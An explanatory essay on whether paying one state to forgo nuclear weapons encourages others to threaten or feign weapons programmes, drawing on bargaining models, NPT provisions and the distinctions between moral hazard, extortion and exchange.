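# Does paying one state not to build a weapon encourage others to threaten to build?

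## Why states are paid not to build, and the objection to it

A nonproliferation inducement is a benefit that one state or group of states (the payer) offers another in return for not building nuclear weapons or for stopping. The benefit may be money, fuel, reactors, technology, a security guarantee or diplomatic recognition. *Proliferation Persuasion* (Volpe 2015), a dissertation on bargaining with nuclear technology, lists seven states that used a nuclear programme to press for concessions: Italy, West Germany, Japan, Pakistan, North Korea, Libya and Iran. In the 1960s, Japan's leaders tied their country's nuclear future to the return of Okinawa, which the United States then administered. In 2003, Libya gave up its enrichment equipment in return for sanctions relief.

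Critics of such deals worry that if one state is paid to give up a weapons programme, third states (those outside the deal) may start one, or pretend to, so that they are paid too. This is a form of moral hazard, the risk that paying for restraint encourages the conduct the payer wanted to stop. How seriously to take the worry depends a good deal on what it costs a state to convince others that it might build the weapon.

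### What a weapons programme consists of

Building a deliverable nuclear weapon takes three stages, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), a study for the US Congress. A state must first produce the nuclear material, which is the hardest stage. It must then build the rest of the weapon around the material (explosives, electronics, a neutron source to start the chain reaction) and fit the weapon to an aircraft, a missile or other means of delivery.

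The material for a bomb can be made by enriching uranium or by producing plutonium. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction; nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 2 and 5 per cent. Uranium at 20 per cent or more counts as highly enriched, and levels above 80 per cent are more useful for bombs. Plutonium forms in a reactor from part of the uranium-238 and is then separated chemically from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, defines 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb.

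Building a bomb is difficult partly because it is expensive. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Introduction and Summary* to the same study puts the cheapest open route to one bomb a year at about $200 million, and a larger secret programme at 10 to 50 times that, with no assurance of success. Iraq spent many billions. These 1993 prices are out of date, but Volpe, writing two decades later, still describes enrichment and reprocessing as the chokepoint. Japan needed eight years to start its first centrifuge plant with foreign help; Iran, under tighter export controls, needed seventeen. The later stages are less of a barrier than one might expect. The basic principles of bomb design have been public for decades, and a competent designer can be confident without a nuclear test that a simple fission weapon will work.

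A state that pursues a weapon also exposes itself to attack. In *“Friendly” Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents*, Dalton (2026) describes a period of several years in which adversaries, allies and domestic opponents can try to stop the programme. Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, and the United States struck Iran's underground facilities in June 2025. Other methods include sabotage, sanctions and killing scientists. Dalton thinks the danger recedes only once the state has an arsenal that could survive an attack, perhaps 100 weapons or more.

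The hard step, however, has a civil use. Commercial enrichment plants make reactor fuel, and operators could reconfigure many of them to make enough highly enriched uranium for hundreds of weapons a year. Even a pilot reprocessing plant can yield enough plutonium for weapons. A state can therefore acquire most of what it needs for a bomb while running, or claiming to run, an energy programme. This gives it nuclear latency, which means it has the technical capacity to build a nuclear weapon but has not built one. Volpe measures the degree of latency by how quickly a state could get to a weapon, and marks three milestones: operating an enrichment or reprocessing plant, having a bomb's worth of material (or being able to make it fast), and turning that material into a working device.

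Spaniel (2019) estimates in *Do Nuclear Agreements Work?* that more than five times as many states could develop nuclear weapons as have done so. In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) count nine nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty asks and grants

Most of the states that abstain do so under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, or NPT. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes the text as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and it treats every other member as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons (Article II) and to accept IAEA safeguards,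 a system of accounting and inspection, on their peaceful nuclear activities (Article III). Nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand over nuclear weapons or help others make them (Article I).

In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and commits members to share equipment, materials and knowledge. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The NPT therefore already gives states something in return for restraint, and it offers every member without weapons the same terms. An inducement to a single state gives that state more than the others accepted when they signed. The others may then make an equal-terms demand, a claim to what that state received, with or without a threat to build.

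Two features of the treaty matter for bargaining. Article IV does not mention enrichment or reprocessing, and nothing else in the text forbids them, so a member can move a long way towards a bomb without breaking the rules. Article X lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. As the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out in 1993, safeguards cannot stop a state from stockpiling material under inspection and then withdrawing. North Korea withdrew in 2003. Withdrawal is under discussion in Iran. Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT* reports a statement that invoked Article X and complained, among other things, that Iran had never received the benefits of Article IV. On 12 November 2026 the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's Supreme Leader,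 asked the authorities to study withdrawal, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026). Iran was still a member at that point.

### The logic of a deal

A state that fears another state will build a bomb can attack the programme, live with a new nuclear power, or offer a deal. Spaniel (2019), in *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, models the choice as repeated bargaining between this state (the payer) and the one that might build (the builder). A bomb would win the builder better terms in their existing disputes, but the builder would have to bear the cost of making it. If the payer concedes most of those better terms at once, the builder no longer needs the bomb, and the two states can share the savings from not building it. In an invented example, the disputed benefits are worth 100 a year, and the builder gets 30 of them while nobody expects it to arm. A bomb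 would raise its share to 50 but cost it the equivalent of 10 a year, so building would net it 40 and leave the payer with 50. A deal that gives the builder 45 leaves the payer with 55, which is better for both. The payer also avoids a war, which is worth a lot if the war would be destructive or its outcome uncertain. The builder has no reason to accept the deal and then build anyway, because the payments would stop and it would be left with 40.

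The builder in this example gets 45, while a state without the option to build would get 30. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), a political scientist's plain account of the model, also observes that the potential to go nuclear brings benefits, which the payer has to provide in every period. The model includes only two states, though, with no others observing them.

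### The objection in four premises

When other states are watching, the difference between 30 and 45 gives them a reason to acquire the option to build, or to appear to have it. The objection depends on four premises.

1. Third states observe the payment.
2. They infer that they would be paid too.
3. The payment they expect exceeds the cost and risk of starting a programme, or of feigning interest in one.
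4. The payer cannot tell them from states that would have built anyway.

If all four hold, the payer should expect more programmes, more threats to build, or a larger bill.

None of the premises can be taken for granted. Some payments are hard to observe. According to Volpe, Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato, linked Okinawa to the bomb in private to avoid damaging the alliance. A third state that sees a payment may also conclude that the payer's reasons don't apply to its own case. Volpe's seven states had all operated enrichment or reprocessing technology, or were close to doing so, when they bargained. A government with only a research reactor and declared ambitions would be rash to infer from their experience that it would be paid too.

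The premise about cost covers two kinds of conduct that differ greatly in expense and risk. Starting a real programme takes years and a great deal of money, and may bring air strikes. Feigning interest, which means signalling a desire for a weapon mainly in order to be paid for giving it up, can take as little as an interview with a minister. But signals that take so little effort are also the easiest for a payer to ignore, so the last two premises are in tension. A convincing pretence may need an actual enrichment plant. Volpe thinks that states do use nuclear technology as a bargaining chip, but accepts the judgement of Victor Cha, a scholar of North Korea, that countries rarely seek it "simply to accumulate negotiating chips".

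The last premise concerns whether a payer can tell an exchange from extortion. An exchange is a deal with a state that would otherwise have built for its own reasons, while extortion is a demand backed by a threat that the state would rather not carry out. A payer would like to make exchanges and refuse extortion, but the two are hard to distinguish because the same enrichment or reprocessing plant fits an energy policy, a weapons plan and a bluff. For example, the historian Leopoldo Nuti, whom Volpe quotes, concluded that Italian diplomats in the 1960s kept raising the subject of atomic weapons without really intending to acquire them, and expected diplomatic benefits from doing so. Yet Italy had a small reprocessing plant in operation by 1966, so Washington could not assume that the diplomats were only talking. Payers have sometimes made the opposite mistake, or may be about to, by treating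 serious interest in weapons as a bluff. Dalton recalls that observers used to dismiss pro-nuclear arguments in allied countries as "attempted security bargaining", but he thinks the present debates in Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea, Sweden and Ukraine deserve to be taken seriously.

The claims that payment leads to more weapons programmes and more threats depend on every premise in the argument. The claim that it leads to a larger bill depends on far fewer, because a state can demand equal terms without threatening or deceiving anybody. It loses almost nothing by asking, and the demand can succeed if the payer finds it awkward to refuse. Evidence that ten governments had asked for the same reactors would therefore support the claim about the bill, but it wouldn't show that any of them had started a new weapons programme.

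A growing number of states bargaining with their nuclear programmes does not prove that paying one encourages others either. In 1975 the Central Intelligence Agency forecast that states would exploit their position on the threshold of a bomb, and that such cases were "likely to become more common". Volpe calls the prediction prescient and points to Pakistan, North Korea, Libya and Iran. These states did bargain with their programmes, but to support the objection, one would have to show that an earlier payment to another state led them to start a programme or threaten to build. Each may have had its own reasons. Volpe stresses that governments pursue several nuclear aims at once. A plant that began as a military project, or as a hedge against abandonment by an ally, can later become a bargaining chip.

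### Two other questions about payment

Whether a state that is paid not to build will keep its word is a serious question, but it is separate from whether the payment encourages other states to threaten to build. Arguments about these deals often confuse the two. Volpe describes a dilemma in which a state's threat becomes more frightening as it gets closer to a bomb, but its promise to stop becomes harder to believe. He concludes that a state bargains best when it has only just mastered enrichment or reprocessing. Spaniel is more optimistic about promises, since in his model the state keeps its promise to avoid losing the concessions. Either could be right without any effect on third states. North Korea's 1994 deal with the United States could have collapsed without producing any imitators, while several states might imitate North Korea's approach even if both sides fully honoured such a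 deal.

A separate question is whether payment restrains the state that receives it. Spaniel argues that agreements explain why so many capable states have no bomb, but this is a strong claim, and others explain it differently. Dalton credits international institutions, security alliances and domestic law, though an alliance is also an inducement if a state gets it in return for restraint. Volpe mentions technical trouble, indecision, and fear of losing an ally's protection. If Spaniel is right, the objection is, if anything, somewhat stronger, because a payment that visibly satisfies its recipient gives other states more reason to seek one than a payment that fails. Even a payment that secures little restraint can set a precedent. India kept its weapons when it gained access to civil nuclear trade in 2008, and other states could still ask for the same access.

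## Moral hazard, extortion and fair exchange

The term moral hazard comes from insurance. A homeowner without insurance bears the whole loss if her house burns down, so she takes as much care as the risk warrants. With insurance, she still bears the full burden of being careful but gets only part of the benefit, because the insurer pays for the damage. She is therefore likely to take less care. Parra and Winter (2023), in *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard*, trace the problem to gaps in the contract. A motor policy, for example, does not specify how closely a driver must watch the road. Insurers respond by making the customer bear part of the loss.

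Parra and Winter distinguish moral hazard from adverse selection. Moral hazard arises when the insurer and the customer know the same things at signing, but the insurer cannot later see how the customer behaves, or cannot prove it in court. In adverse selection, the customer knows something at signing that the insurer does not, such as that her wiring is faulty. Parra and Winter also reserve the term moral hazard for parties to a contract. A factory that pollutes a city's water usually has no contract with the city, so economists call the harm an externality.

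On this strict reading, a third state's behavior counts as moral hazard only if the state has some contract with the payer. The NPT might count as one. It leaves members free to enrich uranium, so a member that builds an enrichment plant in the hope of payment is exploiting a gap in a contract it signed, much as the inattentive driver does. For a state outside the treaty, moral hazard is only an analogy.

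*The Morals of Moral Hazard* (McCaffrey, 2016) describes how early insurers used "moral hazard" loosely, for both the bad character of a customer who might burn down his own house and the temptation that a policy creates for anyone. Arguments about nuclear deals can also confuse these two ideas. Paying one government changes little elsewhere if only a few unusual governments would ever threaten to build for money, but it matters a great deal if the payment would tempt almost any government.

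In *Nuclear Bargaining*, a doctoral dissertation on inducements and sanctions, Reardon (2010) uses "moral hazard" to mean the risk that offering an inducement now encourages extortion later, by the same state or by others that were watching. He admits in a footnote that this usage is imprecise and that, for the analogy with insurance to work, the term should cover only inducements that a state provides whether or not anyone is extorting it.

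Reardon also distinguishes two problems for the payer. During bargaining it does not know what the other state wants, and after the deal it may not know what that state is doing. He calls both problems moral hazard, but by Parra and Winter's definitions the first is adverse selection. The difference matters in practice because inspectors can help a payer check conduct by counting centrifuges, but they cannot establish what a government would have done without the money.

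### Exchange, extortion and explanation

Whether a deal is a fair exchange or extortion also depends on what the government would have done without the money. The political scientist Kenneth Oye, in *Economic Discrimination and Political Exchange* (1992), a book on trade and finance, distinguishes three ways a state can link its conduct on one issue to another state's conduct on a different issue: exchange, extortion and explanation. Stein's *The Politics of Linkage* had already separated coerced, threat-induced and mutual links. Reardon applies Oye's scheme to nuclear bargaining. In the table below, the state that threatens to build controls whether it builds, and the payer controls whether it provides a benefit. In all three cases, the payer would most like to get restraint without providing the benefit.

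| Link | How the threatening state ranks the outcomes | What it does without a link | Effect on the payer of agreeing, compared with no link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | build with payment > restraint with payment > build without payment > restraint without payment | Builds | Better off |
| Extortion | restraint with payment comes top; restraint without payment ranks above building without payment | Does not build | Worse off |
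| Explanation | restraint with the benefit > build without it > build with it > restraint without it | Builds, because it lacks the benefit | Better off |

In an exchange, the state would most like to have both the bomb and the money, but it prefers the money alone to the bomb alone. The payer prefers paying for restraint to keeping its money and facing a bomb. Each side therefore has the preferences of the Prisoners' Dilemma, as Oye (1985) describes them in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*. It would most like to cheat a partner who cooperates, then to cooperate together, then for both to refuse, and least of all to be cheated. If the two act separately, the state builds and the payer pays nothing. Linking payment to restraint removes the outcomes in which only one side delivers, so both prefer the deal.

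An extorter would rather not build, whatever the payer does. It threatens to build only to get paid for restraint that the payer would otherwise get for free.

Explanation covers cases in which the benefit itself changes whether the state wants a bomb. An ally that fears abandonment may want one if foreign troops leave but not if they stay. When it tells its protector this, it is describing its own interests, and the difficulty is getting the protector to believe it. South Korea in the 1970s came close to this. According to Reardon, the United States eased South Korea's worries about giving up its nuclear programme partly by keeping troops there that it had planned to withdraw. The ranking puts building with the benefit third, below building without it. That order makes little sense if the benefit is money, but it is more plausible if the benefit is an alliance that would limit how the state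 could use its bomb.

The payer loses only in the case of extortion. In the earlier example, a state gets 30 of the 100 in dispute without a bomb and 50 with one. The bomb cost 10 a year, so the state would have built it. Giving the state 45 of the 100 was therefore an exchange, and it left the payer with 55 rather than 50, a gain of 5. If the bomb instead cost 22 a year, building would net the state 28, which is less than the 30 it already has, so it would rather not build. If it threatened to build anyway and the payer gave it 45, the agreement and the payment would look the same as before. The payer would again end up with 55, but it would have lost 15, because it would have had 70 without the threat.

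Refusing cannot leave the payer with more than 70 either. If the payer refuses, the extorter may carry out its threat, which leaves the extorter with 28 and the payer with 50, or back down, which leaves both where they started. Reardon concludes that extortion never makes its victim better off.

Oye expects extortion to be uncommon compared with exchange and explanation. Reardon argues that this is because a payer that knew the other state's preferences would refuse, and the other state, knowing this, would not bother to threaten. This reasoning holds only when preferences are known, and Oye accepts that his prediction depends on the quality of information about an adversary's intentions. Governments tend to keep nuclear programmes secret, so there is little reason to assume that a payer has good information. Oye also concedes that he developed his theory together with his case studies, on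 trade and finance in the 1930s and 1980s, so they are not an independent test of it.

Whether a payment is extortion or a fair exchange also depends on when one starts counting. Suppose that 12 of the 22 goes on an enrichment plant and 10 on everything that follows. A state that already has the plant faces only the remaining 10, so it genuinely prefers to finish the bomb, and a payer that negotiates at that point is making an exchange. Yet the state may have built the plant in order to reach that position. A payment of 45 leaves it with 33 after subtracting the 12, slightly more than the 30 it began with. The payment is therefore extortion if one counts from before the plant was built, but a fair exchange if one counts from afterwards. Reardon makes the related point that telling sanctions from inducements depends on how one defines the status quo, though he doubts that any state would take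 on the cost and risk of a programme for the sake of a bribe.

### Four responses by third states

A third state may start a real programme because it expects payment. This is the moral hazard that worries critics, because the payment has produced more of the conduct it was meant to stop. It is also the most dangerous response, because a state that doesn't get the payment it wants still has the plant and may by then want the bomb.

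A state that feigns interest in a weapon mainly creates a problem of adverse selection, because it knows that it would abstain for nothing and the payer does not. The closest parallel in insurance is a customer who claims for a fire that never happened. There is some moral hazard too, because the prospect of payment prompts the pretence, but the immediate harm is that the payer spends money on restraint it would have had anyway. The pretence brings the state closer to a bomb only if it requires real equipment.

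A state that already has a programme may speed it up to raise its price. Such a state is not pretending, and a deal with it could be a fair exchange. But if it installs extra centrifuges because talks are coming, the prospect of payment has again encouraged the conduct that the payer fears. The payer also faces hidden information, because even if it is sure that the state wants a bomb, it may not know how fast the programme would have moved without the talks. A state that has already signed a deal could also break it to negotiate a better one, which would be moral hazard even in the strict sense. Reardon found no sign that North Korea did this, although he thought it the most likely candidate.

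A state that asks for equal terms without making a threat is making a claim of fairness, typically that a state which kept its promise for nothing should not do worse than one that had to be paid. This is not moral hazard, because the state has not changed its conduct, and it is not adverse selection, because the payer knows that the state would abstain anyway. There is also no link in Oye's terms, since the state does not make its restraint depend on the answer. Trade agreements often deal with such claims in advance through most-favoured-nation clauses, which entitle a country to concessions later given to others. The NPT has no such clause for inducements, so a state that asks for equal terms has to rely on argument and diplomatic weight.

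Oye's work on trade suggests that states left out of a deal will press for equal terms. He argues that outsiders lose some of their markets to bilateral trade deals, which gives them a strong incentive to negotiate their own. The parallel is imperfect, because a state loses nothing directly when another state receives a reactor, unless the two are rivals. If a government demanding equal terms adds that it will otherwise reconsider its own restraint, it has linked its restraint to the terms, and whether this amounts to extortion depends on whether it would actually prefer to build.

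### The strong and weak forms of the argument

Critics of inducements often cite the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Reardon separates two versions of their argument. In the strong version, any payment for nuclear restraint encourages other states to pursue weapons in the expectation of bribes, even if the payer was not extorted. In the weak version, payment has this effect only if the payer has given in to extortion or appears to have done so.

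Against the strong form, Reardon in effect denies two of the objection's four premises. He doubts that other states would expect a similar reward for extortion, or that the reward would exceed the cost and risk of a programme. He adds that what other states learn from a payment depends on what the payer got for it. In his view, giving in to an extorter may well invite more extortion, as paying a ransom may invite more kidnapping, but a payer that obtains a valuable concession signals only that it is "a shrewd rational bargaining partner".

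He is less dismissive of the weak form but still doubts it. He thinks that even visible extortion would probably not persuade other states to run the risks of a nuclear programme, and that governments worry more about looking weak than the evidence warrants. He also writes that the literature lacks a rigorous theory of the problem and that the absence of such extortion in a handful of cases does not support a general conclusion. His own cases (North Korea, South Korea and Libya) concern the states that received the offers, so they provide even less evidence about the states watching.

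The distinction between paying an extorter and making an exchange is a good one, but it answers less of the objection than it seems to. Reardon's reply works only against feigned interest in a weapon, and only when motives are visible. If everyone can see that the recipient wanted a bomb and that the exchange was fair, third states learn that the payer pays for genuine programmes. A bluffer whom the payer can identify gains nothing from this, but a state with its own programme has a reason to speed it up, and a state that was close to starting one has a little more reason to start. Demands for equal terms are unaffected or may even become more pressing, because a government that has kept its promises has more cause for complaint if the state that was paid really meant to break the rules.

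### When nobody can see the motive

Motives are often not visible. Reardon stresses that extortion differs from other links only in the preferences of the state making the threat, which the state receiving it may misread. His examples mostly concern American pressure on adversaries. In 1994 the United States regarded its military build-up in Korea as a defensive reaction to North Korean threats, while Pyongyang saw it as extortion. A government watching somebody else's deal faces the same difficulty. It usually knows less than the payer, since it did not take part in the talks and may have little intelligence about the recipient. It sees an enrichment plant, a demand and a payment of 45, but cannot tell whether the bomb would have cost the recipient 10 or 22.

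States also have reasons to keep others uncertain about their weapons capability. North Korea resisted inspections that would have shown how much plutonium it had separated. Reardon explains that if inspectors had found too little for a bomb, the United States and South Korea would have been less willing to make concessions and less afraid to attack. If they had found enough, the United States would probably have made stronger demands.

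Mixed motives create a deeper problem for Oye's categories, which assume that each state has a single ranking of outcomes. Reardon argues instead that a state's preferences emerge from competition between domestic factions, and that inducements work by strengthening the faction that favours compliance. If the army wants a bomb, the finance ministry wants a loan, and neither has yet won, nobody, including the government's ministers, may know whether the state would build without a payment. Another government could reasonably describe the deal as an exchange with the army or as extortion by the finance ministry.

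If an observer cannot tell whether the state was sincere or bluffing, a third possibility is that the payer could not tell either, and paid because a mistake would have done too much harm. Paying would not then be a sign of weakness. In the numerical example, the payer is left with 55 if it pays, whether or not the state is sincere. If it refuses, it is left with 50 if the state was sincere and builds, and 70 if the state was bluffing and backs down. It therefore does better by paying if it thinks the chance of sincerity is above three in four. If a bomb would also bring a risk of war that the payer counts as a further loss of 20, it should pay whenever that chance is above three in eight, even though most of the states it paid might then be bluffing.

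A payment made on these grounds fits neither side of Reardon's contrast. The payer has bargained sensibly, but a third state can infer that convincingly faking a weapons programme would be enough to get paid. If many states bluff in this way, they can cause more weapons to be built as well as waste the payer's money. In the version without the added risk of war, suppose that nine sincere states and one bluffer approach a payer that cannot tell them apart and must treat them all alike. The payer pays all ten. With four bluffers, the share of sincere states falls to nine in thirteen, below the three in four needed to make paying worthwhile, so the payer does better to refuse them all, and the nine sincere states build weapons.

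The payer can avoid this result if it can tell, at least roughly, which states are offering an exchange and which are attempting extortion. Oye argued in 1985 that answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection works only if states can tell the two apart, and that vague definitions and hidden conduct often prevent this. A policy of paying for exchanges and refusing extortion has the same weakness. It is easiest to apply when the recipient's reasons for wanting a bomb are public and long-standing, such as a hostile neighbour that already has one, and hardest when the recipient's intentions are as unclear as Italy's were in the 1960s.

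## When a threat to build is worth making

How many states would bluff depends on what they would lose by bluffing and what they could expect to gain. A simple inequality combines the objection's last two premises, which concern what a state loses by making a threat and how well the payer can tell bluffers from states that really intend to build. The inequality is an illustration rather than a published model, and its numbers don't describe any particular country.

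### The threatener's calculation

Consider a state that has no wish for the weapon itself. A believable threat to build costs it k. The threat gives it a chance p of receiving a payment T, and a chance q of suffering a punishment, such as sanctions or an air strike, that costs it L. The threat is worth making only if

pT > k + qL

A threat is worth making only if the expected payment exceeds the cost of the threat plus the expected loss from punishment. Suppose T is 4 and L is 10. The state can start a real programme, with a working enrichment plant, or feign interest with speeches, studies and a few suspicious purchases.

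| | Real programme | Feigned interest |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a believable threat (k) | 1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of punishment (q) | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Cost plus expected loss (k + qL) | 3 | 0.3 |
| Chance of payment needed (p) | above 0.75 | above 0.075 |

A state has to be fairly confident of payment before it starts a real programme for the money, whereas one chance in thirteen is enough to justify a pretence. But the chance of payment, which depends partly on the payer's reputation, is probably lower for a pretence, because a payer has little reason to pay a government that has only made speeches. If p is 0.8 for a state with a plant and 0.05 for a state without one, only the real programme is worth starting. Critics of inducements would then be right that payment encourages real programmes, the more dangerous response, but wrong that it encourages pretence.

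Reardon doubts that the reward would exceed the cost and risk of a real programme, and points out that very few of the states with the technical capacity for a weapons programme have started one. He argues that if security threats have not usually led states to start, American inducements are unlikely to change their calculation much. This is persuasive about the average state, but the objection holds even if only a few marginal states respond, and for them k may be small. A country that already reprocesses fuel for its power industry spends almost nothing extra on a believable threat. Reardon's evidence also concerns actual programmes, so it doesn't show how many governments might feign interest.

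He does identify a cost that the inequality leaves out. If the payer refuses, an extorter must either carry out a threat it would rather not carry out or lose credibility the next time it makes one. If a refusal costs the state 1 in this way, the chance of payment it needs rises from 0.75 to 0.8 for a real programme, and from 0.075 to 0.26 for a pretence. The risk of having to back down therefore discourages pretenders much more than real builders, at least if they have made an explicit threat, since a state whose minister only talks in public about its options has little to back down from.

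The risk of punishment varies a good deal between states. Benson and Wen (2010), in *A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament*, recount how American governments considered attacking two nuclear programmes and decided against both. In the early 1960s, officials considered striking China's nuclear sites, but these lay deep inside the country and Washington was not sure it had found them all. In the 1993–94 crisis, the Clinton administration estimated that a war with North Korea would kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops and cost $61 billion. Few states that might want to imitate North Korea could threaten losses on that scale. Iraq, for example, could not, and Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981.

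If the chance of punishment for a real programme rises from 0.2 to above 0.3, the threat is not worth making even when payment is certain. If it falls to 0.05, the state needs only a 0.375 chance of payment for the threat to be worth making. The timing of attacks may keep the risk of punishment low at first. In a model summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, a research group, a state that fears another's programme watches it and waits to attack until a bomb seems imminent. A government that planned to stop at an enrichment plant might then feel fairly safe. But the model also produces "mistaken" preventive wars, so the government would be relying on its adversary's intelligence service to judge its progress correctly.

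### Why building must be affordable but expensive

The payment also depends on how much the bomb would cost the state to build. Spaniel finds two cases in which the payer has no need to offer anything. If building costs too much, the state will not build anyway. If the payer would plainly go to war to stop the programme, the state abstains out of fear. Otherwise, the payer makes concessions at once.

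The payer has to concede more when the bomb is cheaper to build. In the earlier example, a state gets 30 of the 100 in dispute without a bomb and 50 with one. If the bomb costs more than 20 a year, building it would leave the state with less than the 30 it already gets, so the threat to build is empty. If the bomb costs 18, building it would net the state 32, so the payer must offer at least that, which is only 2 more than the state already gets. If the bomb costs 10, the payer must offer at least 40.

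If building cost 1, the state would want at least 49 to forgo the bomb. That would leave the payer with at most 51, compared with 50 if the state built it, so the payer would gain almost nothing from a deal. Duck of Minerva explains that when building is too cheap, the payer loses interest in concessions and may have reason to attack. A state can profit from the option to build without using it only if the costs are "small enough to be bearable but large enough to be unattractive".

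Only some countries could expect to gain much by imitating a state that was paid not to build. A poor country with no nuclear industry could not expect a large payment, even from a payer that took its ambitions seriously, because the payer would know that a bomb was hardly worth the expense to that country. A country with engineers, reactors and a dispute in which a bomb would help could expect more. Such countries are also the most likely to want a bomb whether or not anyone pays them, so their bluffs are the hardest for a payer to detect.

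Spaniel's result also implies that making nuclear weapons more expensive to build often leaves both sides better off, according to *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, Stanford FSI's summary of a talk he gave. The state that might build can gain because the higher cost may make the payer willing to deal with it again. Export controls and inducements can therefore work together, since the controls hold down the price of a deal without necessarily removing the reason for one.

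The middle range is less clear-cut in practice than in Spaniel's basic model, which leaves out secret programmes and underground sites. He also finds that a payer unsure of a state's ability, or of what it has already built, may do best with an offer that carries some risk that the state will build anyway. A payer that tries not to overpay bluffers will sometimes offer too little to a state that is serious about building.

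### How far along a state needs to be

A state's chance of being paid also depends on how close it is to a bomb, because progress makes its threat to build more believable but its promise to stop less so. Volpe (2017) argues in *Atomic Leverage* that a state bargains best when it has only just mastered enrichment or reprocessing. He tested this view against the cases of South Korea, Japan and North Korea, and found that it held in all three.

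A state gains less by taking its programme further, partly because it then has to do more to prove that it has stopped, for example by accepting limits on how fast it could get to a bomb or letting a third party mediate. Each step makes such measures more burdensome. Nuclear programmes also become harder to reverse as they mature. In the illustration, if a payer's doubts about the promise reduce the chance of payment from 0.8 to 0.5, a real programme is no longer worth starting for the money, even before counting the cost of the additional work.

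Volpe's finding is mostly discouraging for a would-be imitator. A state with no enrichment or reprocessing has to do the hardest part of a weapons programme before it reaches the favourable range, and a state well beyond that range gains little from pressing on. The temptation is strongest for governments that can reach the range through a civil energy programme. Because they also need the least extra effort to make the threat, a payer should worry about them more than about the many more states that have only a research reactor.

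The finding is a limited guide to imitation because the cases are few and concern governments that chose to bargain with Washington. Volpe himself notes that threats have sometimes failed to move American officials or have provoked a dangerous backlash. In *Threatening Proliferation*, Volpe (2018) also distinguishes states that bargain by design from those that turn to bargaining when a programme runs into trouble. Iran turned to bargaining in 2003, after its secret sites were exposed. A former spokesman for its negotiators described the policy as "turning threats into opportunities". Neither the inequality nor the objection explains a programme like Iran's, since Iran had built the sites before it decided to bargain over them.

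Whether a threat is worth making also depends on what the state wants in return. Australia, West Germany, Italy and South Korea wanted military assistance and defence commitments from the United States. A defence commitment can be worth far more to an ally than any cash payment. An ally has little reason to fear an American attack, but it does risk losing the protection it already has, so its punishment is probably milder than an adversary's but not zero.

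### The payer's bill

Paying can still be the better policy when some states only imitate a real threat to build. Suppose a new weapon would harm the payer as much as losing 30 units of money, one state will certainly build unless it receives 4, and six others are only imitating it. A payer that cannot tell them apart can pay all seven, for a total of 28, or refuse them all and suffer a harm of 30. Paying is better, even though 24 of the 28 goes to states that would not have built even without payment. With one more imitator, the total would be 32, and refusing would be better.

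In the previous section's example, paying made sense only if at least three in four claimants were sincere. Here the share need only exceed 4 divided by 30, or about 13 per cent, because the payment is small compared with the harm a weapon would do. A payer that greatly fears a weapon will therefore pay even if many claimants are imitators. Third states can work this out, which makes imitation more attractive when the payer is most afraid.

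The seven payments raise the total cost without leading to more weapons, but only if the six imitators are bluffing. An imitator that has built an enrichment plant to support its claim may prefer to finish the bomb if the payer refuses, as the previous section explained.

### The screening dilemma

A payer that could identify the six imitators would save 24. It could try to identify them by paying only for visible progress, such as a working enrichment plant, and not for speeches. A sincere builder wants the plant anyway, so this condition costs it little. An imitator would have to spend 1 instead of 0.1 and accept a one-in-five risk of punishment instead of one in fifty.

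Paying only states that have a working plant removes the reward for empty threats, but it may lead some of the states that made them to start enriching uranium. Suppose the payer used to pay half of the states that threatened to build. That was enough to encourage pretence but not a real programme, which is worthwhile only if the chance of payment is above 0.75. Once a working plant guarantees payment, a real programme brings in 4 for a cost and expected loss of 3, so even a state that doesn't want a bomb has a reason to build the plant.

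The payer could require even more progress. If the required work cost 2.5 instead of 1, the total would be 4.5 and no pretender would undertake it. But a sincere builder would arrive at the talks with much of the work done. By Spaniel's reasoning, it would demand a higher price because it would need less to finish the bomb. By Volpe's, its promise to stop would also be harder to believe. Paying early would reduce this danger, but more states would pretend.

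Donors can also learn about a state by giving it technical aid. Spaniel (2022), in *Scientific intelligence, nuclear assistance, and bargaining*, asks why members of the nonproliferation regime give such aid to countries that are contemplating nuclear weapons, when it could help them build one sooner. He argues that donors learn from it how competent the recipient's scientists are, which helps them decide what else to offer. In his model, this information is sometimes worth that risk. But it addresses only half of the screening problem, because a donor may learn that a country could build a bomb in three years without learning whether its government wants to.

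### When ambiguity pays

Benson and Wen study a payer that cannot see what a state wants or whether it has armed. In their model, the state may be "motivated", which means it values nuclear weapons highly, or "normal", which means it gets nothing from keeping them and poses no threat if it does. The state secretly decides whether to arm. The payer then either attacks or offers a reward for verified disarmament, and the state accepts or refuses the offer. Weapons are expensive, but they help the state if the payer attacks.

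Benson and Wen show that arming with certainty to force a payment cannot be part of an equilibrium, a set of strategies that neither side would want to change on its own. If the state knew that an offer was coming, it would save the cost of the weapons, because the payer could not tell whether it had armed and would pay anyway. But a payer that expected no weapons would offer nothing. Payment occurs only when both sides are unpredictable, with the state arming some of the time and the payer sometimes attacking and sometimes paying.

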